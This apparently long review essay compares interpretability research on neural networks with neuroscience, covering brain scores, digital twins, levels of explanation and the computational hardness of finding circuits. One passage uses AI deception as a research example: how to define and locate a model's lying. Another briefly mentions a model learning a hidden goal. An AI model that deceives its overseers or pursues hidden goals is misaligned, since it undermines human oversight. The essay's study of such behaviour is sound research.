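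Feghhi and colleagues built a predictor that contained only this kind of timing information, and none about language. With shuffled sentences, it beat GPT-2 XL in both experiments in the dataset and accounted for 82 and 63 per cent of the variance that GPT-2 XL had explained. When they instead kept each passage whole, in either the training set or the test set, GPT-2 XL's middle layers went from making the worst predictions to making the best.

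They also found out why the untrained model had done well. Sentence length and position in the passage predicted the recordings, and adding the model's activations didn't improve the predictions. An untrained transformer can carry information about length by accident. If its activations are slightly positive on average, say 0.1 per token, adding them up gives 0.7 for a sentence of seven tokens and 1.3 for thirteen.

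For the trained model, sentence length, position and *static word embeddings* explained most of the score. A static embedding is a list of numbers for each word that stays the same in every context. Word sense in context and grammatical structure added only a little. Word meanings are a real part of language, so the part of the score explained by the embeddings is not an artefact like the drift. But researchers can get it without GPT-2 XL, and it is poor evidence that the brain predicts the next word.

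### Newer evidence from language

A later study, *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025), controlled better for the transformer's design by comparing 19 models trained on text with three similar models trained on proteins. It used recordings from one of the experiments that Feghhi and colleagues had reanalysed. The match with the brain disappeared in the protein models, so a transformer's design alone is not enough to produce it. The best text model scored 0.65 relative to a noise ceiling of only 0.32, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.21.

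The protein models had learned nothing about words, so this result can't show whether the text models' advantage comes from grammar or just from word meanings. Parra also removed the numbers that mark each token's place in the text, and scores fell by up to 0.4. This may mean the match depends on word order. But removing them can also remove information about sentence length, which Feghhi and colleagues had found was enough to predict part of the brain's response.

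In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested models of eight sizes at 34 checkpoints during training. Brain scores followed the models' knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their knowledge of the world and ability to reason. This fits the view that the brain's language network deals mainly with language, while other regions do most of the reasoning. It would also explain why a more capable model need not have a higher brain score.

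In their review *Linguistics and Human Brain*, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) treat good predictions as evidence that language models capture some dimensions relevant to human language processing. But they would also want evidence from behaviour, timing, interventions and biology before claiming that the mechanisms are alike. One difference in timing is that a transformer receives all the words of a prompt at once, while a listener hears them one after another.

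### The same features in separate networks

Olah and colleagues proposed that different networks learn similar features and circuits, an idea they call *universality*. In *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on*, Olah describes finding the same weights between the same kinds of unit in networks with different designs. He was tempted to think that such features might be basic building blocks of vision that would also form in people.

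High-low frequency detectors, the InceptionV1 units that respond to fine detail on one side and smooth areas on the other, are a good test because researchers first noticed them in artificial networks. In 2023 Zhuokun Ding and colleagues reported something similar in the primary visual cortex of mice. One part of a neuron's receptive field responded most strongly to a fixed pattern, while the other responded to a texture regardless of where its light and dark areas fell. The border between the two parts tended to line up with the edges of objects where the fineness of detail changed. The neurons differ from the InceptionV1 units, but both could help separate an object from its background.

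This is better evidence for a shared solution than a high brain score, because it identifies what is shared. Mice and networks may still compute the feature in different ways. A few striking matches also can't show how common matches are unless researchers count the features that don't match.

The *Platonic representation hypothesis*, which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, extends universality to networks trained on different kinds of data. They suggest that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. To test this, they took captioned pictures and found each picture's nearest neighbours, the pictures that a vision network represented most similarly. They did the same for the captions in a language model. If a picture of a harbour is closest to pictures of boats, a caption about a harbour should be closest to captions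 about boats. The two sets of neighbours overlapped more for better language models.

The overlap was still only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between that and 1 was noise or a real difference. Different networks also learn from overlapping parts of the internet, which could make them similar even if they aren't converging on reality. Even if all networks converged, they might converge on something that brains don't use. For example, networks and people could both group boats with harbours but recognise the boats by different features.

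### Mapping a model's parts to brain functions

In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried to map a language model the way neuroscientists map the cortex. They used sparse autoencoders to find features in Google's Gemma 2 2B and grouped features that responded similarly across many tasks. They settled on 270 groups, which they call parcels, and gave each a description such as "contradiction analysis".

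They tested the descriptions by using them to predict which new texts would activate a parcel most. These descriptions gave better predictions than those of random groups or single units. Changing a parcel's activity also tended to change the model's output in line with its description. They found partly similar parcels in two other models.

Sun and colleagues report that the parcels predicted the brain activity of people following natural language better than conventional model representations did. The improvement was greatest in *association cortex*, which combines information from several senses and from memory. Because the parcels have descriptions, a researcher can see which functions go with which brain regions. But if the contradiction parcel predicted a brain region well, that region might be responding to something else that often accompanies contradictions, such as the word "not".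 Sun and colleagues don't claim that the model and the brain are biologically equivalent.

### Digital twins

A network can also learn to imitate a brain area directly, as the MICrONS project's digital twin of mouse visual cortex does. In the usual design, which Mineault and colleagues describe, a shared *core* turns each image into a list of features, and a separate *readout* for each neuron uses a weighted sum of those features to predict how strongly that neuron will fire. Training on recordings adjusts both parts, whereas to compute a brain score, researchers usually take a network trained on another task and fit only the readout.

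Mineault and colleagues combined results from ten studies to estimate how much recording a good twin needs. If $F$ is the share of explainable variance that the twin predicts and $t$ is the recording time, their curve has the form

$$\frac{F}{1-F} = C\,t^a$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the brain area. They estimate that predicting 80 per cent takes 3 hours of recording in a macaque's primary visual cortex, 8 hours in a mouse's, and 26 hours in a later area of the macaque's visual system. Further improvement is expensive. Going from 80 to 90 per cent raises the left side from 4 to 9, so if $a$ were 0.5, it would take about five times as much recording. These figures also assume that the test images resemble the training images.

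In 2025 Eric Wang and colleagues reported a twin that does better on unfamiliar images. They trained its core on recordings from several mice watching natural videos, then adapted it to new mice with much less data. It predicted responses to kinds of stimulus it had not been trained on, including moving dots and noise patterns. Researchers could also use its readouts to predict a neuron's cell type, though nobody had given it that information.

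Ding and colleagues used a twin that year to refine the finding that neurons with similar responses tend to connect. The twin let them separate what a neuron responds to from where in the visual field it responds. Among neurons whose fibres came close enough to connect, only similarity in what they respond to predicted which ones connected. They also found this wiring rule in recurrent networks trained on a simple classification task. Removing connections between similar units harmed those networks more than removing random connections, which suggests why the brain might have the rule too.

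### What a stimulus made on the copy can prove

In 2019 Edgar Walker and colleagues used a twin to construct images for particular mouse neurons, and these images excited the neurons more strongly than control images did. Researchers can therefore use a twin to find effective stimuli that they would not have thought of themselves.

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Olah doubts that the experiment shows which part of the image has the effect. Suppose a neuron responds only to edges, but edges in the training photographs usually had shadows beside them. The twin might use both to predict the neuron's response, so the constructed image would contain both. The neuron would fire strongly at this image, and the experiment would seem to confirm that it responds to shadows.

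A neuroscientist can check by showing the animal the edge and the shadow separately. In 2023, Ding and colleagues constructed several images for each neuron and confirmed in living mice that the images made it fire. If a neuron still fired at images with no shadow, the shadow would not be necessary for its response. But recording time limits how many such checks neuroscientists can make, and they must first suspect that the shadow matters.

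Critics also complain that a twin replaces one black box with another. Thompson, in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, illustrates the objection with a network trained to classify natural sounds. It may predict the auditory system better than any hand-made model, but nobody chose its features, so the neuroscientist has two systems to explain. Thompson replies that networks can become more intelligible as researchers develop better tools for studying them. Crook and Kästner also deny any fundamental trade-off between how well a model predicts and how much it helps people understand. They are right that the two can go together, but researchers would still have to test any explanation of the twin in the animal.

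### Where resemblance affects the difficulty

The advantages Olah describes don't depend on how closely a network resembles a brain. Researchers can record every unit and change every weight as easily in a network with a brain score of zero as in one with a perfect score. Neuroscience's methods don't depend on resemblance either. Researchers can use a decoder on any network that spreads information across many parts, and ablation on any network with parts they can switch off.

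Resemblance between networks and brains matters when researchers apply conclusions about one to the other. An account of how InceptionV1 detects curves can be correct regardless of how the cortex works, but it explains human vision only if people detect curves in a similar way. A digital twin of the mouse visual cortex is worth studying only if it behaves like the original. A language model that people use every day is worth understanding even if it works nothing like a brain.

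Greater resemblance would make networks easier to understand in some ways and harder in others. Researchers could borrow more hypotheses from neuroscience, but networks would also share more of what makes brains hard to explain, such as neurons that respond to several things in combination. If networks work very differently from brains, researchers can still inspect them fully but have far fewer hypotheses to borrow.

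## From findings to explanation: rules of inference and formal limits

A researcher might decode a property from one layer of a network, find that ablating a unit in another layer changes the output, and name a feature in a third. These three findings don't yet explain what the network does. Neuroscientists have had the same trouble combining their findings into explanations, and several groups have turned that experience into rules for research on artificial networks.

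### One capacity at four levels

Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, think many studies stop too early. Researchers find a part that affects a behaviour and call it the mechanism without working out what it does. One study they cite found that knowing which layers of a GPT model carry a fact does not guarantee that researchers can edit it there.

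They want researchers to describe a capacity at four levels, Marr's three plus one more. Their example is recalling facts. At the level of the problem, a fact is a set of three items, such as (France, capital, Paris), and the network has to supply the third when given the first two. This definition separates the capacity from the behaviour, because a network could complete "The capital of France is" correctly just by memorising that sentence.

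The next level is the algorithm. In one candidate, the subject, the relation and the two together each raise the scores of associated words, and the word with the highest total wins. With invented scores:

| Word | Raised by "France" | Raised by "capital" | Raised by the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Rome | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| euro | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The added level consists of *primitives*, the basic operations from which the algorithm is built. One candidate is a *key-value memory*, in which each key detects a pattern and each value supplies the information that goes with it:

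$$\text{output} = \sum_i \max(0,\; k_i \cdot x)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the list of incoming activations, $k_i$ is a key, $v_i$ is a value, and $k_i \cdot x$ means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results.

At the level of implementation, ordinary units can do this, with a unit's incoming weights as the key and its outgoing weights as the value. This gives the falsifiable prediction that some units have incoming weights that respond to "France" and outgoing weights that raise "Paris" and "euro".

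Vilas and colleagues also ask how likely a method is to reveal that a proposed mechanism is absent. If a search for "France" keys also succeeds in an untrained network, success in the trained one is weak evidence for the mechanism. The account should also hold for facts about politics and literature, for networks with different random starting weights, and for larger models. It should distinguish a model that never learned a fact from one that learned it but answers incorrectly because of how the question is worded.

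Vilas and colleagues argue that choosing which parts of a network to study and which inputs to try already involves assumptions. They are replying to some researchers who would rather start from the parts and avoid theories about what the network is doing. Neuroscientists had long known where the brain processes speech, but they better understood what those areas do once they had worked out what steps processing speech should require.

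He and colleagues made a similar proposal in the same year that paid more attention to the methods suited to each level. They use deception as an example. At the level of the problem, researchers have to define lying for an AI system and say what makes the model lie or tell the truth. At the level of the algorithm, they ask how it represents the true state of the world and the intention to deceive, and how it combines the two. At the level of implementation, they look for the circuits involved.

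He and colleagues think most interpretability research has concentrated on implementation and neglected the problem. This is particularly risky when studying deception. A feature that is active when a model writes something false might represent lying, playing a character or being unsure. Without a definition of lying, researchers can't design prompts to tell these apart.

### From "this is decodable" to "this is the mechanism"

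Besides describing the levels, researchers need a way to judge when they have enough evidence to make a claim. Hu and colleagues set out principles for this, each addressing a different gap between an observation and a mechanism.

Suppose a researcher uses a probe to decode, from a language model's activations, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. For "The keys to the cabinet are", the probe correctly outputs "plural". To show that she has found the mechanism that produces "are", the researcher would have to establish six things.

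1. The result doesn't depend on the method. Other probes should find the same information in new sentences, and a control task should show that the probe hasn't just learned the answer itself. Later, when she replaces activations, she should check that the result survives a different choice of replacement and a different way of scoring the output.
2. She is studying the right part. If she has found a "plural" unit, she should train a probe on all the other units. If that probe also works, the unit is not the whole representation. If she has found a pattern across many units, she should check whether a few of them would be enough.
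3. The model uses the information. She should change the activations from plural to singular, leaving everything else alone, and see whether "are" becomes "is".
4. She knows what the part does. It might carry the subject's number to the verb, or it might pick out which noun is the subject. If it picks out the subject, disrupting it could make the verb agree with "cabinet" instead, which would also produce "is". The sentence "The keys to the cabinets" separates the two explanations. Switching a number signal to singular should still produce "is", but choosing the wrong noun should make no difference, because both nouns are plural.
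5. She knows how the parts work together. If one part finds the subject and passes its number to another, disturbing the first should change the second. Holding the second at its normal activation should then cancel the effect on the verb, unless there is another route.
6. The account holds elsewhere. She should test it on other kinds of sentence, on retrained networks and on models of other sizes.

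The last test can change the answer to the second. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly consistent across training and model size while the parts that carried it out changed. The researcher should then describe the mechanism as an algorithm rather than a list of units. Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to do everything or to follow a fixed order.

Neuroscientists have studied similar questions about faces for half a century. Early researchers proposed that single cells might represent whole objects or faces, and later ones studied what many cells represent together. Electrical stimulation experiments then showed that certain brain areas affect how monkeys and people perceive faces, but not what those areas compute or how other regions use the result.

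The fourth item on the list is the hardest, because the researcher has to think of both explanations before she can find a sentence that separates them. To use the list, she also has to assume that there is a mechanism short enough to state.

### Whether a short description exists

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that there always is. They point out that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and that students can understand this code. But after training, the network has millions of weights, and the two researchers knew of nobody who felt they understood how it worked.

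They treat understanding as a kind of compression. To understand a system, a person needs a short description that still works. Noughts and crosses has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a similarly short set of rules for Go. However many rules a player learns, the ones left out still contain a lot of information about how to play better.

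Recognising objects may be more like Go. An adult knows that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions a red one. No general principle implies these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. When Lillicrap and Kording wrote, researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 parameters, and people couldn't understand even the compressed networks.

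Physicists can describe a gas by its temperature and pressure without following each atom, and some neuroscientists hope for a similar summary of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording think the comparison is misleading because atoms in a gas are interchangeable and are soon unaffected by their past, whereas each neuron may be unique and may carry traces of the animal's whole life.

They therefore recommend studying the architecture, the objective and the learning rule, which can all be described briefly. The same advice applies to brains. Human DNA contains at most about 6 billion bits, while the brain has about 150 trillion synapses, or 25,000 for every bit. Genes can't specify the synapses one by one, so the rules for building a brain must be far shorter than a full description of the brain they produce.

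Lillicrap and Kording have no doubt that complete access makes a network trained on ImageNet easier to understand than a human brain. But they say brains might have features that make them easier to understand, such as separate modules, nearly linear responses or a lot of noise. A noisy system can't rely on very fine details, so an explanation could leave them out.

Their argument is convincing about the information a network stores, but less so about how the network uses it. A person can learn in a minute how to look up a number in a telephone directory, even though the directory itself can't be shortened much. Similarly, the proposed algorithm for recalling facts combines a very long list of keys and values with a short procedure for using them. Some tasks can also be described briefly. For example, the network that learned clock arithmetic could handle all 12,769 possible sums with one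 trigonometric method.

Knowing how a network was trained also leaves open which solution it learned. The clock network had the same architecture, objective and learning rule when it relied on a memorised table as when it used trigonometry. Whether a particular model has learned a hidden goal likewise depends on which solution training found, and the training code doesn't contain that information.

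Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, also connect understanding with compression, though they note that a zip file is shorter than the original but not obviously clearer. An explanation has to be short in a way that helps people understand. They conjecture that the algorithms networks learn when they generalise are ones that people can understand, and call this the *Principle of Explanatory Optimism*. They argue that the mechanistic programme cannot succeed if the conjecture is false. The clock network is a good example in the conjecture's favour, but it used mathematics that people had understood for centuries. A model that is better than people at some task may have learned an algorithm that no person has thought of.

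### How hard it is to find a circuit

Even if a short explanation exists, finding it may take too long. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 144 attention heads. A circuit could include or leave out each one, so the number of possible sets is

$$2^{144} \approx 2.2 \times 10^{43}$$

A computer that tested a billion billion sets a second would need about 50 million times the age of the universe to test them all.

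A large number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a problem hard. A list of 144 numbers can be arranged in a vast number of ways, but a computer can sort it almost instantly because it doesn't have to try each arrangement. The difficulty of finding circuits depends on whether that search has a similar shortcut.

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied this for networks made only of layers of ordinary units. Transformers contain such layers too, along with their attention heads. One of the problems is called Bounded Local Sufficient Circuit:

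- **Given:** a network $M$, an input $x$, and a whole number $u$ no larger than the number of units in $M$.
- **Find:** a circuit $C$ of at most $u$ units for which $C(x) = M(x)$, or report that there isn't one.

The circuit must give the same output as the whole network on one input after the rest of the network is removed. Adolfi and colleagues prove that finding such a circuit is *NP-complete*. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no known method is guaranteed to find one in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

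The obvious shortcut, removing units one at a time and keeping each removal that does not change the output, can leave in units that are not needed. Suppose three units contribute 2, 3 and −3 to an output of 2. Removing the first gives 0, removing the second gives −1, and removing the third gives 5. Every removal changes the output, so the procedure stops with all three units. But the first unit alone gives 2, because the other two cancel. The researcher has to remove both at once to discover this, and a large network has too many combinations to try.

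The problem remains hard even for networks with few layers. Accepting a circuit that is only close to the smallest possible size does not help either, since Adolfi and colleagues rule out efficient methods for five kinds of approximation.

Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every input is harder still, and even checking a proposed circuit is difficult. If the network takes 100 inputs that can each be 0 or 1, there are about $10^{30}$ combinations to check. In practice, researchers test a circuit on a limited set of inputs. Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains why some circuits look faithful until somebody tries them on different data.

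Some less ambitious searches are easy. Suppose a network gives a certain answer, and would not give it with all its units removed. If a researcher removes the units one by one, in any order, the answer must change at some point. The units left just before the change form a working circuit, and that circuit can't do without the next unit removed. With 144 units, this takes at most 144 tests. Adolfi and colleagues call the result a *quasi-minimal* circuit. It may still include many useless units. They argue that a widely used automatic method, which removes one component at a time, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but unlikely to find the smallest ones.

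It is also easy to find units that respond strongly to one set of inputs and weakly to another, because a program can check each unit separately. This kind of search led to the Jennifer Aniston neuron. But questions about how units work together become intractable.

Adolfi and van Rooij (2023), in *Resource demands of an implementationist approach to cognition*, prove that a similar difficulty would remain for someone trying to understand cognition from its neural parts, even if many practical obstacles were removed. Approximate answers are out of reach there as well. A neuroscientist with perfect recordings would therefore face much the same barrier as network researchers.

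### Several explanations of one behaviour

If a researcher does find a circuit, it may not be the only one. An adder's sum digit is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute this, including

$$(a \lor b) \land \lnot(a \land b) \qquad \text{and} \qquad (a \land \lnot b) \lor (b \land \lnot a)$$

where $\lor$ means "or", $\land$ means "and" and $\lnot$ means "not". The first formula checks that at least one input is 1 but not both. The second checks for $a$ without $b$, or $b$ without $a$. They agree on all four possible inputs. A trained network might contain units for both, so two researchers could each isolate a circuit that works perfectly and publish different explanations.

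Even one circuit can have two interpretations. Suppose a unit is active only when both its inputs are active. If "active" means true, the unit computes "and". If "active" means false, the unit computes "or", because its output is false only when both inputs are false.

In 2025, researchers who searched small trained networks found ambiguity of all these kinds. Several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and individual circuits could be interpreted in more than one way. Several algorithms passed tests in which the researchers intervened on the network's internal states, and a single algorithm could match more than one part of the same network.

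How much this matters depends on what the explanation is for. An engineer who only needs to predict or change a model's behaviour could accept any explanation that lets her do so. But two circuits that produce the same outputs on all the inputs tested so far may produce different outputs on new ones, and an engineer who knows about only one of the circuits won't expect this.

Under Ayonrinde and Jaburi's stricter standard, the steps of an explanation must match the model's intermediate activations as well as its output. This can settle some disputes. For example, the first formula for the adder, unlike the second, needs something that represents "both inputs are 1", so a researcher can look for it in the network. If the network contains units for both formulas, she can ablate each set to find out whether the output depends on one or both. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also argue that each model has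 a single ideal explanation. This claim is hard to reconcile with the small networks in which several algorithms passed the same tests on internal states, unless further tests can tell the algorithms apart.

### Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection, and some replies

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) make a less mathematical argument in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, the best known attack on the field as a whole. They argue that years of mechanistic research have failed to provide insight into how AI systems behave, and they blame a flawed foundational assumption. They wrote it two months after Google DeepMind gave sparse autoencoders lower priority. In the meantime, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for more work on interpretability and hoped for something like an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

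The research has provided some insight, despite the claim that it has provided none. For instance, researchers learned something about how Claude reached an answer by swapping "spider" for "ant" inside the model. The complaint about assumptions is harder to dismiss, because even Ayonrinde and Jaburi, who defend the field, say it depends on an unproven conjecture.

The complexity results leave some room for hope because they concern the worst case. If a problem is NP-complete, no fast method is likely to work for every possible network, but trained networks may be unusually easy cases. Engineers regularly solve large examples of other NP-complete problems, and Adolfi and colleagues show that researchers could translate some circuit problems into one of these, satisfiability, and solve them with existing software. Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have a helpful structure,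 but think the evidence so far is against it, since current methods often disagree with one another and find circuits that aren't faithful to the model.

Researchers may not need a complete explanation. Vilas and colleagues defend *mechanistic sketches*, which are explanations with acknowledged gaps, as long as researchers intend to fill the gaps. Over several studies, researchers have improved accounts of how models recall facts by filling such gaps.

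A partial explanation is more useful for some tasks than for others. Suppose a developer wants to stop a model from giving instructions for making a weapon. If she has found a quasi-minimal circuit, she knows of a unit whose removal breaks it. But another circuit in the same network might still produce the instructions, much as undamaged attention heads can make up for ablated ones. She needs a set of units that overlaps with every circuit that can produce the instructions. Adolfi and colleagues call this a *necessary circuit*, and they prove that finding a small one is intractable. For a narrower question, such as whether a particular group of 20 units contains a set whose removal changes one answer, she can test all of the roughly one million combinations.

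### Training networks to be simpler

Neuroscientists have to study brains as they are, but developers can train a different network that is easier to understand. One way to do this is to force most of the network's weights to be zero, which makes it *weight-sparse*.

Suppose each layer has 1,000 units. In an ordinary network, every unit can receive input from all 1,000 units in the layer before, so a billion paths lead back through three layers from a single unit. If each unit has only ten inputs, there are 1,000 paths, which a person could examine. Sparse wiring may also make the units themselves easier to interpret, for the same reason that it might keep concepts more separate in brains.

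In 2025, OpenAI researchers trained small, sparse language models. These models used smaller circuits for simple tasks than ordinary models of similar ability, and people could understand many of the circuits. But the sparse models took much more compute to train and run than ordinary models that performed as well.

Part of the disadvantage comes from having fewer weights. With ten inputs per unit, the layer of 1,000 units has 10,000 weights instead of a million. To get back to a million, it would need 100,000 units. If the layer before it were the same size, the table of possible weights between them would have 10 billion entries, 10,000 times as many as before, and nearly all of them would be zero. The chips that run AI models are designed to multiply full tables, so they do much of the multiplication by zero even though it contributes nothing. Better hardware or software could reduce this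 waste.

Sparse training also can't explain a model that already exists. A sparse copy trained to imitate it might, like a replacement model, give the same answers in a different way. A sparse network that can answer as many questions about balloons as an ordinary one also has to store as many facts about them, so the list of those facts will be just as long, although the network's procedures may be much easier to follow.
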